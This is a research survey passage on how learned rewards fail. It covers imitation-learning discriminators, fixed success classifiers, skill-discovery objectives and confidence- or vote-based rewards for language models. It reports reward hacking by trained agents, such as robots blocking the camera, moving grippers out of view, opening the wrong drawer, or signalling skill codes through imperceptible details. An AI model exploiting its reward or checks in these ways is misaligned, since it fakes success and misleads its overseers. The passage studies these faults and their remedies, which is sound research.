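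Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated walker and on a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The discriminators received only images. All methods came close to the expert on the walker. On the lifting task, the new method came close to the expert. GAIL with distorted images learned more slowly and ended lower, and GAIL without them learned nothing. On the stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The new method did much better but did not reach the best possible performance.

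As GAIL trained on the lifting task, its discriminator classified fewer and fewer unseen expert demonstrations as successes. The new discriminator recognised all of them throughout training and still rejected recorded failures. However, it classified everything as failure if η was too low and everything as success if η was too high. The right value should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil used a fixed value tuned for each task.

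### Success classifiers that never change

Xu and Denil also tested reward models that had been trained on labelled images in advance and then kept fixed. These models gave too much reward rather than too little. The walker learned to hold a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, where the model still predicted a high reward. The stacking arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

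Their fix adds a second classifier that recognises states similar to the reward model's training data, and sets the reward to zero in all other states. With this change, the policy on the lifting task did about as well as one trained on the true reward. They also tried training several reward models and using the lowest prediction. On the walker, this policy at first did better than one trained on a single reward model, but it soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states it had reached.

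Another fix is to train the classifier on the states where the policy exploits it. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tested this on a real robot arm. For each task, they provided 80 images of a successful result and trained a classifier, using its estimated log-probability of success as the reward. They compared a fixed classifier with one that continually received the policy's own states as examples of failure. In a third version, a person labelled 25 to 75 states during training. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

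| Classifier | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's states added as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Person labels some states | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the states reached since the last question, the program asked the person about the one with the highest predicted success. Singh and colleagues chose this rule because a policy can only exploit states that the classifier wrongly accepts. The person's labels also compensate for a problem that Xu and Denil describe, in which using the policy's states as examples of failure means that its successes are eventually labeled as failures too. With ten trials per result, the difference between 60% and 100% is uncertain, but the fixed classifier clearly failed on all three tasks.

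*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the automatic part of this method in simulation. A four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With a fixed classifier, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal on average. Retraining the classifier with the policy's states added as failures reduced this to 0.64 metres. A robot rewarded only for being at the goal ended 1.61 metres away, so the retrained classifier also gave useful guidance along the way. The distances don't show whether the fixed classifier rewarded the wrong behaviour or gave too little guidance.

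Fixed classifiers are still in use. Robot researchers now often fine-tune policies against large reward models trained on many robots and tasks. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) used one such model, Robometer, to train a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true success signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% with Robometer and 10.0% with the true signal.

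The success rate alone would not have revealed that the robot was also learning to open the wrong drawer, and neither would Robometer's overall accuracy. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were runs in which the robot achieved little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common when its reward exceeds the average reward of the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above doing nothing, so it became more common along with success.

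This is a fault in the estimator, and Luo and colleagues removed it without new labels. They re-rendered each run with the irrelevant objects in their original places, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. But the repair requires someone to know which objects are irrelevant. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini were used as robot reward models, most failures were similar, in that the models predicted high progress when there was little real success.

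### Frozen and retrained discriminators

A frozen reward model's errors are never corrected, so a policy that finds one can exploit it for the rest of training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers, using a discriminator's score as reward, and compared frozen discriminators with ones that kept learning. When the discriminator was trained on the small model's earlier answers and then frozen, exploits appeared after about 300 steps, and answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words). When the discriminator kept learning alongside the policy, they saw no exploits in thousands of steps. However, they required an acceptable answer length when choosing which version of each model to evaluate, so length may have needed some monitoring.

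Retraining has its own drawbacks. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it, that the discriminator's predictions vary widely, and that a perfectly accurate discriminator gives poor guidance. In the worst case, according to *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023), the policy may settle in states that match the expert's irrelevant features but involve no meaningful behaviour.

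Moderate discriminator accuracy does not guarantee a good reward either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a GAIL agent for a table game in which players hit a ball with pegs. Its discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, close to the 50% expected when agent and expert behave identically, yet the agent played poorly. When the researchers probed the discriminator, its score fell steadily as the distance between peg and ball grew. It had learned that experts stay close to the ball, which is true and useful but not enough to teach an agent to play well. The discriminator received single frames, so it couldn't detect how the peg moved over time.

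The large study by Orsini and colleagues suggests how to keep a retrained discriminator from becoming too accurate. They compared seven forms of regularisation, and spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in ordinary machine learning, were almost as good. On the four easiest tasks, regularisation made little or no difference. Discriminators without regularisation worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, so slow learning may itself have acted as regularisation. The discriminator also did best when it trained on examples of agent behaviour from as long a history as possible. In language models, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise found that the reward depends on which of the policy's answers the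 discriminator trains on.

Regularisation mattered more with human demonstrations. Xu and Denil's loss performed best on both tasks that used them. The human demonstrators decided when to stop, while every agent episode lasted 200 steps, so even a skilled agent might not have been able to match the recordings exactly. A discriminator could then keep finding differences that had little to do with skill.

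Orsini and colleagues gave their discriminators lists of positions and speeds instead of images, which left out lighting, colour and most other irrelevant features. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence about tasks where such features are the main problem. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which used images, spectral normalisation helped slightly but failed when there were extra blocks on the table.

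### An adversary against reward hacking

Despite these problems, a retrained discriminator can help defend against exploits of another learned reward. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time, without access to upcoming notes. Its main reward came from frozen networks that scored how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained on this reward tended to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. One musician complained that such a system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

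Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learned to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in a collection of songs. Its reward used GAIL's formula and had the same weight as the reward for fitting the melody. The policy now earned less for constantly repeating a few simple chords, because such sequences are easy to tell from those in real songs. The frozen networks gave less reward for chords that sounded realistic but didn't fit the melody.

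To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, they trained it in two phases:

1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updated once every five policy updates, or 40 times.
2. For the remaining 800, it updated only when its average reward to the policy over the last three updates exceeded 1.0. With GAIL's formula, that corresponds to D of about 0.63, so the policy's chords had to pass as real more often than not.

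The second phase included only 27 discriminator updates, so the discriminator was frozen for most of the training and learned again only when the policy had started to fool it.

The table compares the results. Harmony is the share of the melody's playing time spent on notes in the current chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords from | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
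|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model trained only to predict chords | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought diversity back to about the level of real songs. Across three training runs, the gain in diversity on the test songs was several times the variation between runs, while the gain in harmony was only slightly larger than that variation. A different learning algorithm gave a similar improvement.

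Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system. They rated it significantly higher than an earlier system, ReaLchords, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. ReaLchords had no discriminator, but it was also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, so the ratings cannot show how much the discriminator contributed.

The discriminator did not stop every exploit. The full system also had fixed penalties for malformed output, long silences, early endings and repeated chords. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties, the policy learned to produce invalid sequences, even though no real song contains them. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony on the test songs from 0.497 to 0.456, because the policy followed the melody less closely.

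The discriminator also worked better with less information. When it received the melody as well as the chords, diversity on the test songs fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony fell to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had begun to memorise pairs of melody and chords, as the robot arm's discriminator had memorised the positions of blocks.

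## Skills that earn full reward while barely differing

When an imitator's discriminator relies on irrelevant details, the imitator usually earns too little reward. In skill discovery, irrelevant details raise the reward, because the policy and the discriminator both do better when the discriminator identifies the policy's code, and any detail that reveals the code is enough. Sixteen skills can all earn the maximum reward even if they differ only in the angle of one knee.

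### The reward and its ceiling

In DIAYN, as researchers call the method from *Diversity Is All You Need*, the reward for reaching state s under code z is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With 16 equally likely codes, p(z) is 1/16, and a discriminator that guesses uniformly gives a reward of zero. One that assigns the right code a probability of 0.5 gives 2.08 nats, and one that always assigns it a probability of 1 gives ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Training the policy and training the discriminator both push the average reward towards 2.77 nats.

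The reward formula does not include distance. Suppose 16 skills take a robot to 16 points on a line, one centimetre apart, and it stops within about a millimetre of the intended point. The boundary between neighbouring points is then five standard deviations from each, so a good discriminator almost never errs, and the average reward is only about two millionths of a nat below the maximum. Spreading the points across the whole room would raise the average reward by only that amount.

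Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, explain this by noting that mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the states, such as shrinking the room to a hundredth of its size. Infinitely many sets of skills therefore reach the maximum, and training tends to find whichever is easiest to learn.

Eysenbach and colleagues saw the problem and warned that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. Their full objective therefore has a further term:

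H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The first two terms together equal the mutual information between codes and states. The last is the entropy of the policy's actions, which rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. The paper argues that a skill that moves randomly but must remain recognisable has to stay well away from the states other skills visit, or its random steps will carry it into them.

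The entropy term can add little reward for covering more ground. Suppose two skills share a 10-by-10 grid. If each skill wanders over its own half, the discriminator can always identify the skill, and the average action entropy is about 1.32 nats, by a formula in the paper's appendix. The discriminator is just as accurate if each skill stays in its own corner, where the agent can still choose randomly between the two moves that bump into a wall, giving an entropy of 0.69 nats. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the entropy term a weight of 0.1, so wandering over half the grid earns only 0.06 nats more per step than staying in a corner. They call an even division of the grid the unique optimum, but without the entropy term the two corners are also optimal.

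A robot with many joints can also earn the entropy reward without going anywhere, by holding a recognisable posture with some joints and shaking the rest at random.

Two other design choices affect which skills the agent learns. Eysenbach and colleagues fixed p(z), because an earlier method that learned it drew the most distinct skills more and more often. The other skills got no practice, so the method soon used only a handful. They also kept the term −log p(z), although it does not depend on the policy. Without it, the reward would never be positive, and the agent would gain by ending the episode, as an imitator rewarded with log D does. With it, any discriminator that does better than chance gives a positive reward, so the agent gains by staying alive. In a task that ends when the robot falls, a safe, distinctive pose earns the full 2.77 nats at every step, while running earns no more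 and risks a fall.

### Robots that pose

In a 2022 study, Park and colleagues trained DIAYN on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, using pairs of random numbers as codes instead of items from a list. The robot learned to take different postures while staying in place. The result was the same with codes of five numbers, and with DADS, a related method whose reward depends on how well a network predicts the next state from the code.

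To measure the effect, the researchers compared the first and last states of each episode. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, robots trained with DIAYN or DADS ended closer to their starting state than robots following a random policy.

Park and colleagues trained HalfCheetah's skills for either 500,000 or 2 million episodes, then trained a second policy to jump hurdles by choosing among them. With DIAYN and DADS, the second policy scored lower when it used the skills trained for longer. They explain that these methods favour predictable behaviour. A running robot drifts off course, which makes its code a little harder to identify than that of a robot holding a pose, which looks the same every time.

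These findings conflict with the original DIAYN results. Eysenbach and colleagues reported that HalfCheetah learned to run in both directions and do flips, and that Ant learned to walk along curves but never in a straight line. Their HalfCheetah also used its skills to learn hurdle jumping quickly. Both accounts can be right, because if running and posing earn the same reward, which one the agent learns may depend on details such as the weight on entropy and the length of training. The falling hurdle scores suggest that useful skills can appear early and then fade.

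In a later study, *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) also found static skills. They trained DIAYN and DADS with 16 separate codes, closer to the original design, and ran each method eight times on Ant and HalfCheetah. Both methods discovered only poses and did not spread the robots' positions. The evidence is not fully independent, because Seohong Park led both studies and the second reused source code from the first.

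### A code in the height of a limb

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes how a skill code can become undetectable to a person while a network can still identify it easily. The agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan which skill to use next. Each code consists of three numbers and stays fixed for ten steps. A discriminator tries to recover the code from the states that follow, and its log-probability for the right code is added to the task reward. This is meant to stop the policy from ignoring the code.

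An appendix describes a hypothetical walking quadruped whose model can predict a limb's height at a given moment very precisely. Whether the limb rises 9 or 10 centimetres hardly affects the walk, but the policy can use the height to signal its code. The discriminator then correctly infers the code from the height, and the agent earns the reward for diverse skills even though every skill looks the same.

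The centimetre example is hypothetical, but Xie and colleagues also show a real collapse. In one trained agent, different codes all produced the same visible motion, a clockwise turn. The researchers do not establish which detail, if any, distinguished one code from another.

Their remedy was to add random noise to the discriminator's input. Suppose there are two codes, and the noise on the limb's height has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the two heights are 1 centimetre apart, the best possible discriminator is right 54% of the time, and the average reward is about 0.005 nats. If they are 20 centimetres apart, it is right 98% of the time, and the reward is 0.63 nats out of a possible 0.69. The noise therefore sets a rough minimum on how much skills must differ to earn much reward.

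The policy could still get round this minimum by using many small differences at once. If 400 inputs each differ by 1 centimetre and have independent noise, the discriminator can combine them and do as well as it would with a single difference of 20 centimetres. A discriminator that sees many joints over many frames may have enough inputs for this. Xie and colleagues do not report how their results changed with the amount of noise, so the collapsed agent is better evidence that the problem exists than that noise solves it.

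### Too little reward for unfamiliar states

Skills can also stay close together because of what *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) calls pessimistic exploration. When a skill reaches a state the discriminator has never seen, the discriminator has no basis for identifying the skill's code. With 128 codes, a skill can earn up to 4.85 nats in familiar states. In a new state, it earns zero if the discriminator assigns every code equal probability, and −2.06 nats if the discriminator assigns the right code a probability of 0.001. The policy learns to avoid the new state, even if the skill reaches it reliably and no other skill goes there.

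The low reward comes from an error in the discriminator's estimate. The true probability of the code in that state is 1, so a perfect discriminator would give the full reward. The error can persist because the discriminator learns only from states the policy visits, and the low reward keeps the policy away from that state.

Strouse and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach all but one cell, and the discriminator received only its final position. Agents trained on the usual reward learned at most 30 skills and barely left the first room. Their skills nearly filled that room, which has about a quarter of the cells.

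The remedy is an ensemble-disagreement bonus, this time for several discriminators:

bonus = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

If two discriminators both give two codes equal probability, the terms cancel and the bonus is zero. They should make these predictions when two skills really do visit the same state. If one discriminator gives 90% probability to the first code and the other gives 90% to the second, their average is even, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the bonus is 0.37 nats. This bonus should fade as the discriminators see more examples and their predictions converge.

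With the bonus, agents explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, reaching around 90 in the best runs. A bonus for rarely visited cells did about as well. Using several discriminators without the bonus helped only a little, so the gain came mainly from the bonus.

On 57 Atari games, where counting visits is impractical, the ensemble bonus also increased the number of skills. Random network distillation did not help, and its best weight was approximately zero. Strouse and colleagues suggest this is because the method was designed for fixed task rewards, while the reward in skill discovery keeps changing.

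On Atari, the ensemble's discriminators never converged when they had hidden layers, so their disagreement was not a reliable sign of unfamiliarity. The researchers used 40 linear discriminators instead. Endless static might also keep such an ensemble in disagreement, as it did for some of the curious agents described earlier, but the researchers did not test this.

The bonus does not address skills that barely differ. Strouse and colleagues count skills by raising 2 to the power of the average reward in bits, so 16 perfectly recognisable poses count as 16 skills. They acknowledge that a higher count is not obviously valuable, and they also measure how many goals the skills can reach, how many points they earn and how much of each game they cover. These also improved.

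In the grid, adding skills did increase exploration, because two skills that end in the same cell are indistinguishable. An agent with 128 skills has to use distant cells once it runs out of nearby ones. A robot with continuous joint angles does not run out of distinguishable positions so easily, since it can always add skills that differ only slightly in those angles.

### Limiting what the discriminator sees

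One way to prevent skills from encoding their codes in irrelevant details is to remove those details from the discriminator's input. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on Ant, giving the discriminator only the position of the robot's centre of mass. The discriminator could then no longer infer the code from leg angles, and the skills became more useful for walking to a series of waypoints.

Restricting the discriminator to certain variables requires the designer to know in advance which ones matter, and it rules out other useful skills. A discriminator that sees only position gives no reward for learning to turn on the spot or flip over. The restriction also doesn't require skills to differ by much, because a discriminator can still use position to distinguish skills that end one centimetre apart.

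*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a more flexible method called Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery, or DUSDi. It maximises the mutual information between skills and chosen target variables, and minimises the information skills carry about other variables. If the target is a cup's position, the policy loses reward when the skill code can also be inferred from a plate's position. This penalises encoding the skill outside the target, but different codes could still produce only very small differences in where the cup ends up.

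### Paying for distance

The 2022 study by Park and colleagues makes distance part of the reward. Their method, Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD), starts from the usual reward for codes made of continuous numbers. A network φ turns each state into a list of numbers as long as the code, and the discriminator's guess at the code is the change in φ between the first state, s₀, and the last, s_T. If the discriminator's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around this guess, the average log-probability is, up to a constant,

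E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z] − ½E[‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²]

The first term grows when the change in φ is large and points in the direction of the code. The second penalises large changes. LSD drops the second term and adds a constraint for every pair of states x and y:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

The constraint prevents the network from raising the reward indefinitely by scaling up its outputs, so the reward can grow only if the robot's state changes. If states are positions in metres and the code has length 1, a skill that moves the robot one centimetre earns at most 0.01, and one that moves it five metres can earn 5.

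On Ant, LSD learned to travel far from the start in almost every direction. The researchers divided the floor into squares and counted how many the robot entered in 200 episodes. LSD covered more squares than every other method tested, including those given only the robot's position. It also covered the most ground on a simulated humanoid. Removing any one of its three components (the unnormalised product with z, the use of differences in φ, or the constraint) drastically reduced coverage on Ant.

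With a fixed list of N skills, programmers usually write each skill's code as a list of zeros with a single 1. These codes average 1/N in every position, so under the new reward the agent can earn reward by running to the same distant place whatever its code. With 16 codes, the agent earns an average of a sixteenth of the distance travelled, even if φ changes in only one position. The old mutual-information reward would have been zero for this behaviour, because the destination doesn't depend on the code. Park and colleagues fixed the flaw by replacing the zeros with −1/(N − 1), which makes the codes average to zero.

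Rewarding distance also favours the parts of the state that can change most. With continuous codes, LSD mostly learned to walk as far as possible. φ barely depended on the angles of Ant's legs, which swing back and forth and so add little to the total distance. With 16 discrete codes, LSD learned more varied skills: five walks, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

### Paying for what is hard to move

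Rewarding distance causes a further problem with robot arms. In the three Fetch environments, an arm can push, slide or pick up an object. The state includes the positions of both the arm and the object, so an agent rewarded for distance can get a high reward just by moving its arm. The 2023 study by Park and colleagues found that agents trained with LSD, DIAYN and DADS moved the arm and largely ignored the object. The earlier LSD experiments with these arms had avoided the problem by counting only the object's movement.

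Controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD) replaces ordinary distance with a distance that depends on what the current skills rarely achieve. A network learns to predict the average next state μ(s) and its variance Σ(s). The distance between successive states s and s′ is

d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

For a single variable, this is the squared deviation from the prediction divided by the variance. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 centimetres for the gripper's next position and 1 millimetre for the object's. An unexpected movement of 1 centimetre then counts as 0.04 for the gripper and 100 for the object. As the agent learns to move the object, the object's variance rises and its advantage over the gripper shrinks, so something else becomes more rewarding.

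The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave, turning on a light and lifting a kettle, without giving any method a task reward. After training 16 skills, they ran 50 episodes with random codes and counted a task as learned if at least one episode completed it.

| Method | What the reward favours | Tasks completed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---:|
| CSD | Changes that the current skills rarely produce | 10 |
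| DIAYN | States that identify the code | 4 |
| LSD | Large changes of any kind | 2 |
| DADS | Next states that the code makes predictable | 0 |

One success in 50 is a low threshold, so the table measures the variety of the robots' behavior more than their reliability. Even so, LSD completed fewer tasks than DIAYN, the method it was meant to improve. Rewarding distance had helped Ant to walk, but in the kitchen it rewarded the robot for moving its own body.

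Records from the kitchen also show the reward shifting to new objects as intended. After about 4,000 episodes, the distance measure assigned a large value to moving the sliding cabinet. That value fell once the robot had learned to move the cabinet, and the robot went on to the kettle and the microwave.

CSD's distance resembles a curiosity bonus because both are high for transitions to which a network assigns low probability. However, CSD is less vulnerable to a noisy television because its reward also requires the change to align with the code. Random images appear regardless of the code, so they would earn no reward on average.

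LSD and CSD learned different behaviour even when the researchers restricted both methods to the object's position. In the task of picking up an object, LSD mostly threw it away and learned to pick it up in three of eight runs, while CSD learned to pick it up in all eight. Throwing is an efficient way to earn a reward for distance, but it is of little use for putting the object in a particular place.

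CSD has biases too. Its designers warn that it may miss slow skills, because it still favours large changes. It also gives a transition the smaller of its forward and backward distances, so something hard to do but easy to undo earns less than its difficulty would suggest.

### Paying for time

Neither kind of distance suits an agent that sees through a camera. A change of lighting alters every pixel, while a robot crossing a large hall may alter only a few. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

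Their objective replaces the KL divergence inside mutual information with the Wasserstein distance. KL divergence depends on how far two distributions overlap. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so skills that end further apart score higher. In practice, the reward at each step is the same as LSD's,

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

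but the constraint is that φ may change by at most 1 between states that are one step apart. With a code of length 1, a place 50 steps away can earn up to 50 in total, and a pose three steps away can earn up to 3, however different it looks.

METRA was the first method to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from camera images. Its network φ has only a few outputs, so it tends to represent whatever takes the longest to traverse. On open ground, that is usually the robot's position.

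*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations where this reward works badly. On a humanoid with 69 controllable joint rotations, METRA produced jerky motions, with the arms, legs and head moving independently. The motions were varied, but it is hard to imagine a task that would need them.

The other situation involves repeated movements. METRA's rewards over an episode add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, so they depend only on the first and last states. If the robot senses only its own body, a complete walking cycle returns it to its starting state, and the rewards over that cycle add up to zero.

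Adding the robot's position in the world rewards walking again, but it also creates an exploit. Position, unlike joint angles, has no limits, so the agent can earn unlimited reward by travelling in a different direction for each code, whatever its body does on the way. Rho and colleagues also tried adding a clock. The agent could not speed up the clock to earn more, but training became very unstable because poses that φ had placed far apart could occur at similar times.

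### Starting from human motions

Rho and colleagues used DIAYN's reward but changed what the codes mean. They took 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before training the policy, they trained the discriminator to map all moments of one recording to the same direction in a 16-dimensional space, and different recordings to different directions. On average, the similarity between a moment and its recording's direction was 0.99998, where 1 means identical.

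The policy then trained on two kinds of code. In 70% of cases, the code was the direction of a recording, and a frozen copy of the discriminator rewarded the robot for states that pointed in the same direction. In the rest, the code was a random direction, and the robot learned a new skill with a discriminator that continued to train but had to stay close to the frozen one. Each episode began from a moment in a recording, which kept new skills near recognisable human movement.

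The robot learned all five kinds of movement and useful variations on them. For example, it learned to turn while sidestepping or moving backwards, although the recordings of those movements contained no turns. Plain DIAYN and METRA produced nothing that closely resembled the recordings.

Rho and colleagues prove that the states in a recording earn the maximum reward, and that the reward does not rise as the robot moves away from them within a small neighbourhood. The proof does not rule out more distant states that also earn the maximum. Because all moments of a recording earn the same reward, the reward alone does not favour moving from one moment to the next. Other parts of the system help with both problems. The discriminator receives five successive frames and a measure of progress through the motion, and an imitation episode ends if the robot's body strays too far from the recording.

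ASE, a comparison method in the same study, learns skills from human motions with a reward like GAIL's, and it had the survival problem familiar from adversarial imitation. When the researchers trained a second policy to use those skills to reach a goal, the robot often stood still. They explain that the reward stayed positive even when the robot did not produce the desired motion.

### An objective fault with an estimator fault beside it

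Skills that barely differ result from a flaw in the training objective, not from an inaccurate discriminator. Even if the discriminator gave the true probability of every code, 16 recognisable poses would still earn the full 2.77 nats. A better discriminator can even make the problem worse, since it can identify a code from a smaller difference. Xie and colleagues' remedy fits this diagnosis. It makes the discriminator's input less accurate, which is a sensible way to stop a policy from relying on differences too small to matter.

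This fault is weaker than the noisy TV in that the objective allows poor skills without strongly favouring them. A curious agent earns more from static than from a familiar corridor, however good its predictor, whereas a skill learner earns the same from 16 poses as from 16 long runs, apart from a small advantage for poses when running is less predictable. Something other than the objective must therefore determine which kind of skill the agent learns.

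Pessimism towards new states can tip the policy towards holding poses instead of running. Early in training, the discriminator has been trained on poses near the start but not on distant places, so staying near the start earns more reward. A perfect discriminator would remove this advantage and leave the choice between poses and runs nearly even. The experiments on Ant cannot show how much of the robots' immobility came from pessimism and how much from poses being easier to learn. A direct test would be to add Strouse and colleagues' bonus to DIAYN on Ant and see whether the robot begins to travel. The closest evidence comes from the LSD study, which included APS, a method with a separate exploration bonus. The bonus was not enough to make the robot move far and consistently.

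LSD, CSD and METRA all change the quantity that earns reward, which is the right kind of fix when the fault lies in the objective. But each new quantity can also be high for behaviour that nobody wanted. An arm that throws an object does move it a long way, and a humanoid that walks off in 16 directions does reach places many steps apart, so more accurate estimates of distance would not have changed either behaviour.

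## Language models paid for their own confidence

In skill discovery, the policy and the discriminator are separate networks. Some training methods for language models use one network for both jobs. The model answers a question, and its reward depends on how confident it is or how often it gives the same answer when asked again.

### Rewards without an answer key

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. Given a question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Its reward usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests.

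Answer keys and tests are expensive, because experts have to write them for each subject. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, add that future models may solve problems that people can't easily check. They replaced the key with a measure of confidence called self-certainty:

r = (1/T)·Σ KL(U‖p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the model's probability distribution for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the reward is zero if each has a probability of 0.25, 2.08 nats if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and 5.52 nats if one has 0.9997 and the others 0.0001 each. The reward does not depend on whether the token is right, and it has no upper limit, so it can keep rising long after the choice of token is practically settled.

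Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used agreement instead. The model answers each question n times, and each answer y earns

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common result, and 0 otherwise

Under a majority vote, if 14 of 32 responses give 8 as the final answer, 10 give 9 and the rest are scattered, the 14 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, even if 9 is correct. Both methods then compare responses to the same question, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. Once all the responses to a question agree, a majority vote gives them the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from that question.

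An imitator's discriminator has its own weights and learns from recordings of an expert, so it adds information the policy lacks. Self-certainty is computed from the policy's own probabilities, or those of an earlier copy, and a majority vote only counts the policy's own answers. Neither adds information about which answers are correct, so both rely on the model already being right more often when it is confident or consistent.

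A program can calculate self-certainty exactly, so any exploit of it comes from a fault in the objective, not the estimator. A majority vote can have an estimator fault, because a small sample may miss the model's most common answer. More samples would fix that, but they wouldn't make the most common answer correct.

### Gains close to those from an answer key

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500), a code-writing test (LiveCodeBench) and a test of predicting what code will output (CRUXEval).

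| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models trained on either internal reward did nearly as well in mathematics as models trained with the answer key, and those trained on self-certainty did better on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty helped more on code because it rewards the whole line of reasoning and not only the result. With a 14-billion-parameter model, self-certainty slightly beat the answer key on both mathematics tests. It also raised MATH500 scores in other model families, from 43.6% to 47.6% for Llama 3.2 and from 30.2% to 37.2% for OLMo 2.

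Some of these gains come from learning to answer in the right form. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it mostly answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. The reward still mattered, because random rewards made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority vote as the reward and tested it on problems from other mathematics competitions. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. With two of the three training sets, the gains matched those from training with an answer key.

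*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how a model can learn from votes that are often wrong. Each update combines contributions from many questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct votes on different questions tend to push the model's weights in a common direction, while wrong votes push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out.

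To test this, they used the same set of answers to calculate the updates that majority votes and true answers would each cause. On all five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction after a correction for sampling noise. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random did not change the direction either. But when they chose which 20% to reverse by answer length, the errors added up because they followed a rule, and the cosine between the two updates fell from about 1 to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Self-certainty scored 0.90 in the same comparison because it favours confident answers to every question.

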